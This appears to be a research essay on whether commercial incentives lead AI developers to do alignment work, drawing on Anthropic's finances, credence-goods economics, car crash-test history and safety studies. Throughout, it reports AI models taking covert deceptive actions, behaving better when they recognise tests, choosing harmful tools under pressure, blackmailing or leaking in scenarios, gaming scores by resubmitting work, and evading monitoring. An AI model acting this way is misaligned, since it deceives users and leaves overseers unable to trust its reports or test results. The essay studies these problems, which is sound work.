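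Outsiders can't easily check either. METR said testing a model before release can't establish whether it has merely become better at evading monitoring, because finding that out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. In October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported on a pilot review for which OpenAI gave them some of that access. According to The Straits Times, they found a weakness that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

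## Safety as a reason to choose a supplier

Customers who can't tell whether an agent has stopped misbehaving or only hides it better may go by its developer's reputation. Anthropic is the main test of whether a reputation for safety sells AI. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) recounts that its founders left OpenAI because they worried that it wasn't on a path to develop AI safely. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying the company has shown "that it’s possible to build carefully and succeed commercially". His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, told Wired in December 2025 that no customer asks for a less safe product. She compared Anthropic's reports on its models' faults to a carmaker's crash-test results.

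Anthropic also hopes to start what it calls a race to the top, in which rivals have to match its safety work. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it promised to put in place before building more dangerous models. OpenAI published a similar policy three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had asked the leading labs for such policies in the autumn of 2023, so the labs may have been responding to governments more than to customers.

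### Why businesses bought Claude

Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $41 million in 2023 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a passage that puts revenue for all of 2025 at $4.6 billion. Competitors have reason to take seriously a company that grew this fast while presenting itself as the careful one, but it is much harder to show that customers chose it because it was careful.

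Enterprise Technology Research (ETR), a survey firm with no stake in an AI developer, found that the share of businesses using Claude rose from 21 to 48 percent in the year to March 2026. According to SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now*, ETR attributes much of the rise to coding assistants. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers in April 2026, based on data from Ramp, which handles companies' spending. But payment data don't show why businesses chose a supplier.

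Investors' surveys mostly agree with ETR. The venture firm a16z, which has a stake in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* and linked Anthropic's gains to its most advanced models and to coding. Trust in the leading labs had also grown, but The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* says this was true of both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can't explain why customers moved from one to the other.

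Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic, has surveyed businesses about why they switch models. In its 2024 survey, quoted by Willison (2024), security and safety came first at 46 percent, followed by price at 44 and performance at 42. By mid-2025, according to heise's *Changing of the guard*, performance had reached 61 percent, while price stood at 36 and "security and compliance" at 22. The categories differ, so some of the fall in security's share may come from the wording, and the later survey had only 150 respondents (TechBriefly, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market*, 2025). Companies that choose "security" are also probably thinking about data leaks, which have little to do with whether a model pursues the right goals.

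Some customers do name safety as a reason for choosing a supplier. In VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's safety obsession became enterprise AI's killer feature*, an engineering director at the security company Palo Alto Networks said that Anthropic put more weight on safety and security than other developers did. But his company also reported building features 20 to 30 percent faster with Claude. A customer who gets both safety and speed can sincerely praise the safety even if they would not have given up any speed for it.

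Anthropic puts ability first in its own filings. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, it tells investors that its success depends in large part on having the most advanced and capable models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). It also says that adoption starts with individuals who find Claude valuable and then push for it at work, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). The prospectus probably understates how much safety contributes to Anthropic's success, because investors don't like to hear about costs. thezvi thinks Anthropic uses the prospectus to play down how much it is willing to pay for safety.

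Much of the growth also came from customers who already used Claude. A group of customers that spent $100 one year earlier now spends about $900, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). An agent that writes code for hours uses far more computing than a person asking questions, so spending can rise ninefold even if nobody's opinion of Anthropic changes.

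Revenue in 2026 gives a rough test. It more than doubled, from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, then grew only 47 percent, to $17 billion, in the third. thezvi connects the slowdown with models that users disliked and a strong competitor from OpenAI, though summer may also have reduced demand. A slowdown for the first two reasons is what one would expect if customers mainly pay for ability.

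Still, "coding ability" and "alignment" overlap, because part of what customers call ability is that an agent doesn't fake its results. The evidence suggests that businesses pay for alignment that makes the work better, but the surveys give little sign that they choose a supplier for safety beyond that.

### Promises under commercial pressure

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades itself against them, as Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that one-sided commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world isn't safer if one company stops while the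 others race ahead.

Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to pause only if it has a significant lead. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues designed, a developer's precautions also depend on its lead, and for the same reason. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, so it still holds back in some cases. But it decides case by case, so customers can't hold it to a rule.

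Revenue more than doubled in the following quarter, whereas sales should have suffered if the old promise had been a major reason to buy Claude. Anthropic had released a strong new model, Opus 4.6, that same month, so some customers could have left without it showing in the totals, but there can't have been many.

That week Anthropic was also in a dispute with the US Defense Department, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. When a deadline passed on 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which could also drive away military contractors. Anthropic sued in March.

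The contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, about 1 percent of what Anthropic went on to earn in the first half of the year. Many people approved of the refusal, and the Claude app reached the top of Apple's US download chart that weekend. The larger threat was to Anthropic's business with contractors, and the company still listed the Pentagon among its risks in October (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

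Limits on how a model may be used are separate from alignment. A perfectly aligned model could be an excellent tool for mass surveillance, because it would do what its operator wanted. Alignment was relevant to one part of this dispute, because Amodei also argued that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Otherwise, the episode is evidence about whether a company can afford to protect people who aren't its customers. Anthropic could, at least for a few months when demand for its coding tools was rising fast.

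Anthropic estimates in its prospectus that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms, probably including other AI labs that train models on Claude's answers. That is $1.7 to $2.3 billion in nine months, at least eight times the value of the Pentagon contract, so enforcing every limit would cost Anthropic far more than defending two of them did.

Customers also object to safeguards that get in their way. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic was trying to relax some safeguards on its Mythos and Fable models because customers complained about how often the models refused requests. Anthropic had also required customers to let it store their data for safety monitoring, then introduced a monitoring system that doesn't require storing it. Relaxing the safeguards may sacrifice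 some protection for sales, while the new monitoring system is closer to an ordinary technical improvement that lowers the alignment tax.

### When buyers can't judge what they bought

Economists distinguish goods by when a buyer can judge them. A shopper can see a shirt's colour before paying but only learns how well it washes after buying it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which a buyer can't judge even after using the product, or can judge only at great expense. A patient who recovers after having their appendix removed doesn't know whether they needed the operation.

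An AI system has search, experience and credence qualities. Price is a search quality, which a company can compare before it signs up. Whether the code works is an experience quality, which the company learns within weeks. Whether the model would sabotage its work in some rare situation is a credence quality, because a safe model and a dangerous one would both provide months of good service.

Darby and Karni were particularly interested in sellers who diagnose a problem and also sell the repair, such as garages. AI developers are in a similar position because they test their own models, decide whether the results are good enough, and sell the models. Darby and Karni thought that repeat business would reduce fraud but not eliminate it, because checking costs money.

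Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler showed in 1981 that repeat business can lead a company to keep up its quality, because it would lose profitable future sales if customers found that quality had dropped. Carl Shapiro added in 1983 that a newcomer has to sell good products at the price of poor ones until buyers learn the difference, so the higher price it charges later partly repays its investment in reputation.

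Their argument can be extended to qualities that rarely come to light. Suppose skipping a piece of alignment work saves a developer s per customer each year, customers have a chance d of finding out each year, and the developer discounts future income at a rate r. If discovery would cost it a share k of its profit from then on, it does the work only if its yearly profit per customer is at least

r × s / (d × k)

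Let the saving be $10 and the discount rate 10 percent:

| Chance of discovery each year | Profit needed if all of it is at risk | If a quarter of it is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $4 |
| 20% | $5 | $20 |
| 5% | $20 | $80 |
| 1% | $100 | $400 |

Even a thin profit is enough to deter a supplier from selling a product with a fault that customers would notice within the year, but no profit is enough as the chance of discovery approaches zero. The right-hand column matters for Anthropic because, if most customers stay for the coding, a safety scandal puts only part of its income at risk, and its valuation of over $1 trillion overstates what it stands to lose. Businesses are also complaining about Claude's price and looking at cheaper models, which makes it harder to charge a lasting premium.

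A developer's discount rate depends on how long it thinks its ordinary business will last. According to thezvi, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. A developer that expects such work to decide the contest within a few years has less reason to worry about its reputation in ten years. If the first sign of a hidden fault is a catastrophe, customers will leave too late to make a difference.

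A company can also try to reassure buyers by changing who controls it. Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that people turn to nonprofits for services they can't check, because nobody there can pocket the savings from doing the job badly. Anthropic has moved partway toward this structure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the people its conduct affects, and trustees with no financial stake elect a majority of its directors. But shareholders still receive the profits, and thezvi notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees.

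### When safety sold cars

Daniela Amodei's comparison with crash tests is useful because safety has sold cars at some times and not at others. Few buyers wanted Ford's optional seat belts in the 1950s. General Motors offered airbags in some of its larger cars between 1974 and 1976 and sold only about 10,000 cars with them. By 1990, Chrysler had made a driver's airbag standard in the cars it built in the United States. Its chairman, Lee Iacocca, was advertising the airbag, though he had long said that safety doesn't sell. In the meantime, the government had required carmakers to phase in automatic protection for front-seat occupants, so Chrysler's rivals faced much of the same cost.

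Independent tests also gave buyers new information about car safety. Euro NCAP, a European programme that crashes new cars and publishes star ratings, released its first results in 1997. The Rover 100 got one star for protecting its occupants, its sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making it by the end of the year. Volvo earned four stars within months, although carmakers had complained that the rules were too strict for anyone to do so.

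Crash ratings let buyers compare the safety of cars, which they could hardly judge before, but the first to benefit were the people inside the car. Euro NCAP also scored how badly a car would injure a pedestrian, and for years carmakers improved that score much more slowly. In 2009 it made pedestrian protection part of the overall rating, so a car could no longer get top marks while doing badly on it. An AI rating scheme could similarly withhold a high reliability mark from any model that failed on harm to people other than its users.

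### Where market incentives run out

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield set out the general argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three had ties to OpenAI. Askell later joined Anthropic. They start with the reasons that companies in most industries have to make safe products, even without altruism. Customers can leave, people who are harmed can sue, and regulators can fine a company or keep its product off the market.

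They expected these incentives to fall short for AI because of uninformed customers, harm to outsiders, the race to be first, and courts and regulators that may understand a new technology too poorly or too late.

They saw cooperation as a way out of the race and studied what makes it more likely. Companies cooperate more readily when they trust each other to do so, gain more from everyone being careful, and lose more from everyone being careless. It also helps if a careful company loses little when others cheat, and a company that cheats gains little from its rivals' care. Alignment work that sells reduces the careful company's loss, even where it doesn't recover its full cost. But Kaplan's explanation for dropping the pause shows how far the industry still was from cooperating in 2026. Anthropic had made the promise alone for over two years, and decided that it couldn't keep it while others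 went ahead.

### Competition on a measured score

Will Rinehart is more optimistic about what competition has already achieved, and cites Petri, an auditing agent that Anthropic released in 2025. Petri puts a model through realistic conversations designed to bring out deception, sabotage, flattery and other faults, and a second model scores the results. Jan Leike, by then at Anthropic, called the result an imperfect alignment metric that researchers could work to improve. Misalignment scores fell sharply at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI during 2025 as models became more capable.

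He fits this into an argument by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that societies learn what is safe mostly by trying things, finding the errors and correcting them. Each correction makes the next one easier. Stopping because the next step might be dangerous would mean giving up that knowledge. On this view, companies that compete to release models also compete to find and fix their faults.

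xAI is an awkward case for him. He calls its record "a different story altogether", although it faces the same competition as the others. Its model Grok has hardly any share of the business market, which might mean that the market punishes poor alignment, or that Grok is weaker at the work businesses want. And Petri would have been just as useful to a monopolist. Nobody has shown that customers choose models by their Petri scores, so concern among researchers may explain the improvement as well as competition does.

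The best reply to Rinehart is that a falling score may reflect progress only on what the score covers, and cars are again a good example. In 2012 the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began crashing the driver's-side front corner of cars into a barrier, and carmakers strengthened their designs. Four years later it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had done well on the driver's side. Only one would have earned the top rating, and some manufacturers had reinforced the side that the Institute tested.

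A model that developers tune against an automated auditor could improve in the same lopsided way. The Institute could find a car's weak side by crashing a few more cars, but testing a model is harder because it can sometimes recognise a test. Wildavsky's method also depends on errors that people can notice and survive, which is a reasonable assumption for chatbots that flatter and agents that fake their tests. Rinehart warns that the trend may not hold for models at the next order of magnitude of capability.

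## Deception that customers cannot see

A scheming model would hide its faults, so customers may not notice them or complain until the damage is serious. People who doubt that commercial pressure will lead to enough alignment work usually have this failure in mind.

### Whether anyone would demand proof

In *Want to win the AGI race?*, a March 2023 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that even a developer who only wants to win should spend far more on the hardest alignment problems. He expected society to block the release of any system that people widely believed had, say, a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity. The company that built AGI first would then be unable to sell it without also convincing people that it was safe. This argument doesn't rely on customers wanting safe products.

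Aschenbrenner expected frightening AI incidents to cause a reaction like the one to covid, when American society went from hardly paying attention in February 2020 to lockdown a few weeks later. He thought the reaction would probably be clumsy, but an overcautious society would make a convincing alignment method worth even more. The method would be valuable even if the reaction wasn't certain. Suppose releasing a system would earn $20 billion, and there was a 50% chance that public fear would block the release. A method that removed the fear would then be worth up to $10 billion.

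He also gave a reason that doesn't involve catastrophe. Developers align current models by having people judge their output. If a superhuman model writes 100,000 lines of code that nobody can follow, a company can't be sure that the code won't break the law, and it will hesitate to let the model run its business.

If Aschenbrenner is right, work on scheming can pay for itself even if no customer asks for it. But the money comes from people's confidence in the method, so a method that only looked convincing would earn the same $10 billion and might be cheaper to develop.

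One reader of the essay similarly objected that commercial incentives push companies to build systems that appear to do what users want, rather than systems that really do it and keep doing it as they become more powerful. The reader expected companies to spend heavily on avoiding public embarrassments like the one Microsoft's Bing chatbot had just caused, and much less on preventing deception. The reader also thought outside researchers should avoid work the market already pays for, because companies will do it anyway.

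Another reader defended Aschenbrenner by pointing out that he was counting on governments, the press and industry standards as well as buyers, and that official tests might be harder to fool than customers. This seems the fairer reading of the essay. The remaining disagreement is about how soon governments will act and how good their tests will be.

Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment team, doubts that even good tests would be enough. In an exchange with a researcher who expected the largest technology companies to try hard to make their systems do what they want, he agreed that they would eventually work on the problem. But he thought that for many uses people would be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that seemed to do a good job, satisfied the board and did well on the best audits people could understand. Market demand for it might therefore run out before alignment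 reached a safe level. He also worried that companies would start too late, because AI may improve quickly and it's hard to expand a research field in a hurry.

Christiano's buyers pay for the best audit available and are still wrong. This is a problem for the reputation argument, in which a developer does alignment work only if customers are likely enough to find out that it didn't. Scheming is worse for that argument than an ordinary hidden fault, such as a weak seat belt, because a scheming model might get better at passing inspections. The developer's incentive to do the work could then fall as the fault became more dangerous.

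### Training a model not to scheme

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried to remove deceptive behaviour from models. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) illustrates the problem with the example of a stock trader who could earn more by breaking the law and covering their tracks. To outsiders, a trader who hides this well looks as honest as one who follows the law, and more successful.

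The researchers couldn't measure scheming directly, so they counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They found this behaviour in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all in artificial situations designed to bring it out.

OpenAI used a method called deliberative alignment, which trains a model to read written principles and reason about them before it acts. Simply penalising the covert actions OpenAI caught might have taught the models to hide them better. The first of these principles rules out covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations, treat uncertain cases as violations, and refuse and alert a person if it can't obey the rules. OpenAI hoped that a model that understood the reasons for a rule would also apply it in situations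 the training hadn't covered.

Other researchers then tested the models with 26 evaluations covering more than 180 environments that differed from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold in both models, from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

The improvement was much smaller on conversations that resembled real use of ChatGPT, including cases where the model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't. Deception in these conversations fell from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. OpenAI warns that the two measures aren't directly comparable and doesn't fully understand why the second improved less.

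One possible reason is that the models often recognised that they were being tested. A model acted covertly more often when the researchers removed this suspicion from its written reasoning, and less often when they inserted it. Both the training against scheming and ordinary reinforcement learning unrelated to scheming made models more aware of tests.

An extreme case shows how far this could distort the result. Suppose a model acts covertly in 20 percent of the situations it believes are real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 35 percent of tests, researchers will measure a rate of 13 percent. If training then raises recognition to 98 percent and changes nothing else, they will measure 0.4 percent. This is the same fall that OpenAI reported for o3, but the model would be as deceptive as before in real use. The truth is probably much better, because deception also fell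 by more than half in the realistic conversations, which a model has less reason to mistake for tests, but those conversations didn't include the complicated scheming that worries people most.

The experiment also tested only the easier case. In a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn explained that the researchers did nothing to make the models resist the training. Earlier work on "sleeper agents" tested the harder case, in which a model is instructed to keep its hidden behaviour.

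### Which customer would have paid

A programmer would pay for the improvement in realistic conversations, because a false claim that code works wastes the programmer's time. But the programmer would not notice whether a model acts covertly in 13 percent or 0.4 percent of OpenAI's artificial environments. OpenAI says that models currently have little opportunity to scheme in ways that cause significant harm. A customer who paid extra for this larger improvement would mostly be paying for protection against later models.

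A bank that lets agents move money has more to lose and might ask a supplier to prove that its model doesn't scheme. The supplier could show the bank its test results. But OpenAI acknowledges that a model that has stopped scheming and one that has learned to hide it look the same from the outside. The bank would pay the same price for either, so it would be rewarding the supplier for passing the tests.

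Some of the principles probably also make the product slightly worse. A model that treats every uncertain case as a violation, and stops to alert a person when it can't comply, will interrupt its users more often. OpenAI's account gives no figures for this effect or for the cost of the training. A rival that trained its model only to stop making false claims about finished work could offer most of what the programmer wants without the interruptions. The race model makes the same division between paying and residual safety, and there profit from paying safety did nothing to increase residual safety.

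OpenAI did the work anyway. It also added scheming to the research covered by its safety framework, and supported a $500,000 competition to find faults in models, with scheming among the topics. So developers sometimes do alignment work that customers don't pay for. But how much they do then depends on their other motives, weighed against the money they could make elsewhere.

### The cost of readable reasoning

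OpenAI's researchers could study the models' suspicions because the models had written them down. A chain of thought is therefore one of the few ways to see the reasoning behind a model's good behaviour. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes checking whether a person can follow the chain of thought (legibility) and whether it contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer (coverage). A chain of thought could pass both tests and still misrepresent the model's actual reasoning, so the paper suggests using the checks as an early warning that monitoring is getting harder.

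*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions, any of which can fail. One is that a model needs written reasoning to solve complex problems. This would fail if the model's design let it reason in internal numbers instead of text. Another is that people can read what the model writes, which they couldn't do if its language gradually drifted away from ordinary words.

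There seems to be no published measurement of how much developers give up by keeping reasoning readable. They have probably given up little so far, because leading models already reason in text. Developers that avoid training against a model's chain of thought do lose something, since such training might make the reasoning look or work better. The loss would be larger if unreadable reasoning became more efficient. If it could do the same work with half the computing, a developer that kept its models' reasoning in text would face a performance tax of 100 percent on Leike's measure, and he thought that even 10 percent might be too much in a competitive market.

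Customers are unlikely to reward a developer for paying this tax because they often can't see the reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the original text, and Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models omit the reasoning by default. A summary can be clear even when the original text is not. Even Apollo needed special access from OpenAI to read the originals for the scheming study.

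However, readable reasoning helps developers find faults in training and catch agents that cheat. Developers therefore have some reason to preserve it, as long as doing so has little downside. OpenAI has asked the whole industry to preserve it, which is sensible if each developer would be tempted to abandon it once a rival had.

### What improves when models become more capable

Customers pay for capability, so safety that improves automatically with capability needs no separate reward. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested which kinds of safety improve this way. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety benchmarks. They reported the relationship as a correlation, which is 100 percent if the two rankings match exactly and −100 percent if one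 is the reverse of the other. In every row, a higher benchmark score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knows everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less social stereotyping | 29% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31% |
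| MACHIAVELLI | Seeks less power in text games | −46% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| Biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to general capability. A company can raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and they recommended that safety researchers focus on problems that larger models won't solve.

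The first three rows support the optimistic view, because companies competing on ability will improve these scores without trying to. Competition on ability alone would make the scores in the last rows worse. The results also suggest that better models are better at recognising that an action is wrong but not reliably better at avoiding it, and scheming is a problem of behaviour. None of these benchmarks tested for scheming, and the study is now two years old. A correlation across models also can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the extra alignment work that richer companies may do on their larger models.

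Later studies of newer models also mostly found that good behaviour doesn't come automatically. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) let AI agents choose between a safe tool and a harmful one that would complete the same task, and told them about the harm. The safe tool kept returning errors while the pressure to finish increased. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool in 79 percent of cases and OpenAI's o4-mini in 15.8 percent. The rate for o4-mini rose to 59.3 percent when the researchers gave the harmful tool an innocent name but kept the warnings. A model's capability had little to do with how often it chose the harmful tool.

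*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests the same question more cautiously. It examined up to 22 models and found that the answer can depend on how a single benchmark is scored. In that benchmark, R-Judge, a model decides whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Models' general knowledge had a correlation of 0.71 with a score that gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 with the share of safe records they correctly recognised. On R-Judge's official score, a program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five real models.

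More knowledgeable models were also better at finishing tasks (0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). These figures are rough because they come from only about 20 models, and the paper describes its analysis as exploratory.

Comparisons within model families give similar results. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test about human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found that safety rises and falls from one generation of models to the next, depending largely on alignment methods and specialised training. Its highest safety rankings went to Claude models, so a developer that does this work can achieve good results.

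### Cheap labour for alignment research

AI agents may make that work much less expensive. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned Claude Opus 4.8 agents to correct ten faults in small open models, one fault at a time. The faults included sycophancy, reward hacking and deception, which here meant that a model under pressure stated something it knew to be false.

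Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one searched the literature, proposed a training method, applied it for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw its score on three to five benchmarks and tried again. The agents could read each other's results but couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general ability.

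The agents reduced all ten faults. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, they closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, in conversations run by the auditing tool Petri, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is reassuring, given that carmakers reinforced only the side of the car that the crash test hit. The methods generalised because the agents used several benchmarks at once, since agents that worked on a single benchmark didn't find methods that did.

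Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults the humans had worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because they kept the best of roughly 150 attempts while the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

The agents were still much cheaper, at about $4 an hour each compared with $150 for a human researcher. Five agents running for the full 48 hours cost $960, excluding the chips, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. The development tax for faults like these is falling fast.

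In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65 percent of the gap on ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. However, the agents had improved the model against the same kind of audit that produced the final score. The researchers did reject methods that made the model more likely to recognise tests, which partly addresses the problem in OpenAI's study.

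All of this depends on having a score to improve. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to research that people find hard to judge, and that agents have nothing to work towards when a fault is too new or rare to have a benchmark. The paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, although the version on Anthropic's blog is titled more broadly, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Some faults may also appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each experiment slow and expensive. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents study how to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, a problem closer to the hard cases. The agents outperformed human researchers there too, but they again had a score to measure their progress.

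Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI agents could produce a convincing but wrong assessment of a new model's safety even if the agents weren't scheming. Capability research mostly has targets that are easy to measure, but alignment research often has to infer from indirect evidence how a model would behave in situations that are too dangerous to try. Training also rewards the agents for research that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that people miss.

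Cheap AI labour could then lower the alignment tax in dollars and raise it relative to the rest of the budget. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on capability research, 90 percent of it on work that a test can score, and $10 million on alignment research, 80 percent of it on such work. AI agents then make all the scorable work ten times cheaper:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | $100 million | $19 million |
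| Alignment research | $10 million | $2.8 million |
| Alignment as a share of capability spending | 10% | 15% |
| Part of alignment spending that no test can score | 20% | 71% |

These figures are invented, and the result reverses if a larger share of alignment research than of capability research can be scored. But if Bowkis and colleagues are right that the share is smaller, automation will mostly remove the easiest part of the alignment tax. Researchers can help by turning vague problems into measurable ones, although a benchmark that a scheming model can recognise would have the same problem OpenAI had.

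### Motives other than sales

Developers are among the heaviest users of their own agents, which gives them a reason to care about faults their customers can't see. A company selling a model can profit from a false assurance that the model is safe, but gains nothing from deceiving itself about the agents that write its code and train its next model. Leike pointed out that a developer may also accept a much higher alignment tax on systems it uses internally. The November 2025 study of reward hacking suggests that stopping agents from cheating during training can also prevent the sabotage that a developer should fear.

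This is a good reply to the claim that nobody would pay. It doesn't fully answer Christiano, because a developer can also be a satisfied customer, since it judges its agents with the same kinds of audits and is in a hurry. Chen and colleagues found confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by their agents. In most of those 39, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that its monitor had caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tended to reveal it in their reasoning, but it warned that this might not be true of future models.

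Race models already assume that developers would suffer in a catastrophe themselves, and close competitors in these models still take too few precautions. This motive for caution also depends on how likely a developer thinks a disaster is. If its AI passes every test because it recognises them, the developer will underestimate the danger and, like Trammell's overconfident lab, take more risk.

The third motive is fear after a visible failure. Early scheming will probably be clumsy, as it was in o3, and each public failure may make companies and governments more careful. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 after its agents broke into other organisations' systems show that this can happen. But a lack of detected failures would be hard to interpret, since monitors may be missing more of them.

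OpenAI expects stronger models to be better at scheming, so the warnings are most useful while models are still bad at hiding their scheming. Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on the warnings, because the public has to be frightened before it will demand proof.

Cleo Nardo, who writes about AI safety, has put rough numbers on how much ordinary incentives can achieve:

| What would be enough to produce aligned AI | Nardo's credence |
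|---|---|
| Ordinary techniques for training and deploying models | about 15% |
| Ordinary market incentives, if those techniques aren't enough | about 30% |
| Familiar government measures such as liability and audits, if markets aren't enough | about 20% |
| Something more unusual | about 35% |

The four figures add up to 100 percent, so they seem to divide up all the possibilities. If so, Nardo gives a 45 percent chance that techniques and markets will be enough without government action. This is one person's estimate, and Nardo says the numbers are rough and the boundaries between the categories are unclear.

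Readers questioned the emphasis on markets. One asked why customers' preferences should achieve more than researchers' wish not to be killed by what they build, which exists even without a market. Another objection was that regulation, not the market, gives companies a reason to avoid harmful products, and that regulation may come too late if AI improves very quickly.
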